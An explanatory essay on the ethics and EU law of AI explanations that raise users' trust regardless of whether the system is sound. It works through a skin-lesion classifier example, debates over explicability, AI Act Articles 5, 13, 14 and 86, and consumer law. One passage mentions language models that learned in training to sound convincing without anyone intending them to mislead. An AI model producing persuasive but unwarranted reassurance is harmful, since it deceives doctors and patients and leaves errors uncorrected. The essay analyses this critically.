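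Judging the company only by results is also odd, because it did the same thing at both hospitals. If it never tested either classifier, it was lucky at the first hospital, and we would hardly praise it for that. The doctors there were lucky too, like the one who trusted a good classifier for its polished screen. We can sort cases by whether someone trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is sound, and whether the person's reasons are good. Only two of the eight combinations are well placed: trusting a sound system for good reasons, and distrusting an unsound one for good reasons. An explanation that raises trust equally well for any system doesn't help anyone reach either.

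Intent matters too, but mainly to how much we should blame the company. A developer who creates unwarranted trust without realising it is careless, while one who discovers the effect and keeps the display is deceiving people, but patients run the same risk in both cases. If we condemned only bad intent, we could also say little about language models that learned to sound convincing during training without anyone meaning them to mislead.

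The main fault, then, is the method. A company could instead show the doctors how often they and the classifier had each been right. At the first hospital, doctors who saw that the classifier was right 95% of the time and they were right 80% of the time would have a good reason to follow it more. At the second, doctors who saw that the classifier was right 60% of the time and they were right 80% of the time would have a good reason to ignore it, and would then make 800 correct diagnoses instead of 640. This method helps at both hospitals because its effect depends on how good the classifier is, so any trust it produces is warranted.

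The question is hardest for a hospital where honest evidence works less well than reassurance. Suppose the track record persuades doctors to follow the sound classifier for only 600 patients in 1,000. They would make 890 correct diagnoses, 30 fewer than with the appealing display. Someone who cares most about patients might accept a little manipulation to gain those 30 correct diagnoses. But the hospital could instead instruct its doctors to follow the classifier unless they can state a reason not to. The doctors would know about the instruction and could object to it, and the hospital could withdraw it if the classifier got worse. If the appealing display had already won the doctors' trust, it might be that nobody would notice it needed to be withdrawn.

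Raising trust is not wrong in itself, but it becomes wrong when the method would have raised trust just as much in a bad system. How serious the wrong is depends on the harm that follows. Reassurance of this kind might still be justified in an emergency where no open method was available, but someone would have to show that the system was sound and that honest evidence had failed. A company could not show either of these from a rise in trust scores alone.

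### Who is responsible

Cheon divides the duty to make systems explicable among several parties. Developers have it most directly, because only they can build a system that people can understand. Organisations that adopt a system should demand explicability from developers, and regulators should make sure that developers provide it. Cheon says other considerations can outweigh the duty, such as accuracy in diagnosis or speed in an emergency. A duty not to mislead is harder to outweigh, because a system can show the diagnosis alone if there is no time for a good explanation.

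The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide responsibility sensibly by having each party take the measures that its role and control over the system best equip it to take. For explanations, this puts most of the burden on the developer, who knows which versions of the display it tried and why it kept one. If a separate language model writes the reasons, as in the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, whoever combined the two systems is best placed to notice that the reasons don't come from the classifier.

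The hospital can test the classifier on its own patients before buying it, and it decides how long an appointment lasts. A hospital that allows four minutes per patient can't reasonably expect doctors to check every explanation.

The doctor is answerable to her patient, and she is at fault if she ignores a warning she had time to read. But Cheon asks how she could be held responsible for following a system that nobody had made understandable to her. The same doubt arises if she was given an explanation that hid the system's flaw. Blaming her for missing what a company deliberately hid would be unfair, and it would leave the company free to do it again.

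### What people subject to a decision can claim

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that explanations should go to the people who use a system, not the people it is used to judge. Users need to keep control, meaning the ability to accept or overrule an output. A rejected loan applicant has no such control. She may learn that her debts were too high for her income, but she can't tell whether that was a fair reason to refuse her unless she knows about lending.

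Cheon replies that explanations have purposes besides control. People affected by a decision also have an interest in whether their trust in it is warranted, and an explanation can be necessary for judging this even if it isn't enough. The applicant can take the reason she was given to a debt adviser or a lawyer, who will know whether lenders normally use that threshold, but neither can do anything with a refusal that gives no reason.

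Her claims differ from the doctor's because someone else has already made the decision and she needs to know whether to contest it. A reassuring letter harms her if it persuades her that the bank treated her fairly when it used the wrong income, because she will not appeal and the error will stand. The bank may also take her silence to mean she is satisfied.

The patient is somewhere between the two, because he can refuse a treatment but mostly depends on his doctor's judgment of the classifier. He is therefore entitled to a doctor whose trust in it is warranted, even if he never sees an explanation. He can also fairly expect to be told that a machine contributed to the diagnosis and how often such diagnoses are wrong.

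### What the EU's AI Act requires

The most detailed law on these questions is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or because it belongs to a product regulated by other EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Four articles of the AI Act bear on explanations.

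| Article | What it does | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) | Bans harmful manipulation and deception | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| 13 | Requires enough transparency to interpret outputs and use them appropriately | Providers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Requires systems that people can oversee, while staying aware of overreliance | Mainly providers | Same dates as Article 13 |
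| 86 | Gives affected people a right to an explanation | Deployers | 2 August 2026, with limits |

A provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally. For the mole classifier, the company would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer.

Article 5 comes closest to banning misleading explanations. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions all hold. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone else, so the ban could apply when a system deceives a doctor and a patient is injured as a result.

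Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the ban can apply without any intention to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines in the same way. The law therefore agrees with the moral argument above that intent isn't decisive, but it differs in requiring significant harm and leaving room for lawful persuasion. An explanation that led someone to watch a dull film would be legal under Article 5, however misleading it was.

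Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly. It also expects providers to prevent foreseeable deception. For example, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards before release to keep the chatbot from causing significant harm through manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Authorities have to assess each case on its facts. An appealing display on a classifier that misses many melanomas could plausibly meet all the ban's conditions. This would be hard to prove, because someone would have to show that the display, and not the doctor's haste, led to the cancelled biopsies.

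The European Commission publishes the current text of the other three articles. Article 13 requires instructions that state a high-risk system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The company would therefore have to disclose poor results on dark skin where they matter. But the instructions go to the hospital, and the doctor may never open them. The article also requires the provider to describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its outputs, but it doesn't require an explanation for each output.

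*Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers interpret the output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to enable this awareness will be hard to enforce and that the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a company could put a warning to doctors about automation bias under a display that causes it. The Digital Omnibus also softened a separate duty on training, so organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support such understanding.

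### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and excludes some of those. A rejected loan applicant could use it, but generally not a patient whose biopsy was cancelled because of a medical device.

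Formally, the right in Article 86 already exists. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, as the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) confirms, and the postponement doesn't mention Article 86. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Under the European Union's amended transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt from everything except Article 5, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, these rules mean the right applies to very little at present, and a bank could keep an old scoring system outside it for years.

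Other law partly fills the gap. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In a February 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. This comes close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy it.

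*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes a practical test for Article 86 that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that reassured an applicant but gave her nothing to dispute would fail this test. Article 86 itself does not set out any such test.

### Consumer law and the missing evidence

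Consumer law applies alongside the AI Act. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from misleading consumers. Even correct information can break this rule if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. Omitting important information can also break it. The directive doesn't require proof of significant harm, so it covers cases that Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't. If an app for checking moles at home used flattering explanations to persuade people to keep subscribing, the practice could be unlawful even if nobody fell ill. The directive wouldn't protect a hospital that bought the same software, though separate rules prohibit misleading advertising to businesses.

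None of these rules expressly requires a company to show that its explanations calibrate trust. Article 13 requires the company to report how accurate the system is, but not how accurate doctors are when they use it with the explanations. A regulator could argue under Article 14 that doctors can't interpret outputs correctly if they follow most of the wrong ones, but the article sets no threshold and doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

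Consumer law comes closest to requiring such evidence, because courts and authorities can make traders substantiate factual claims. A company that advertised "Our explanations help you spot mistakes" might have to produce an experiment in which some of the system's outputs were wrong. A company that displayed the same explanations without making claims about them would not, even if they raised users' trust.

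Technical standards could change this. A system that follows the EU's official standards counts as meeting the corresponding parts of the Act, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality. O'Neill's Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit can support trustworthiness and so help people to place and refuse trust intelligently. An auditor could do this for explanations by showing doctors a system's right and wrong diagnoses, with and without the system's explanations, and publishing how many of each the doctors followed.
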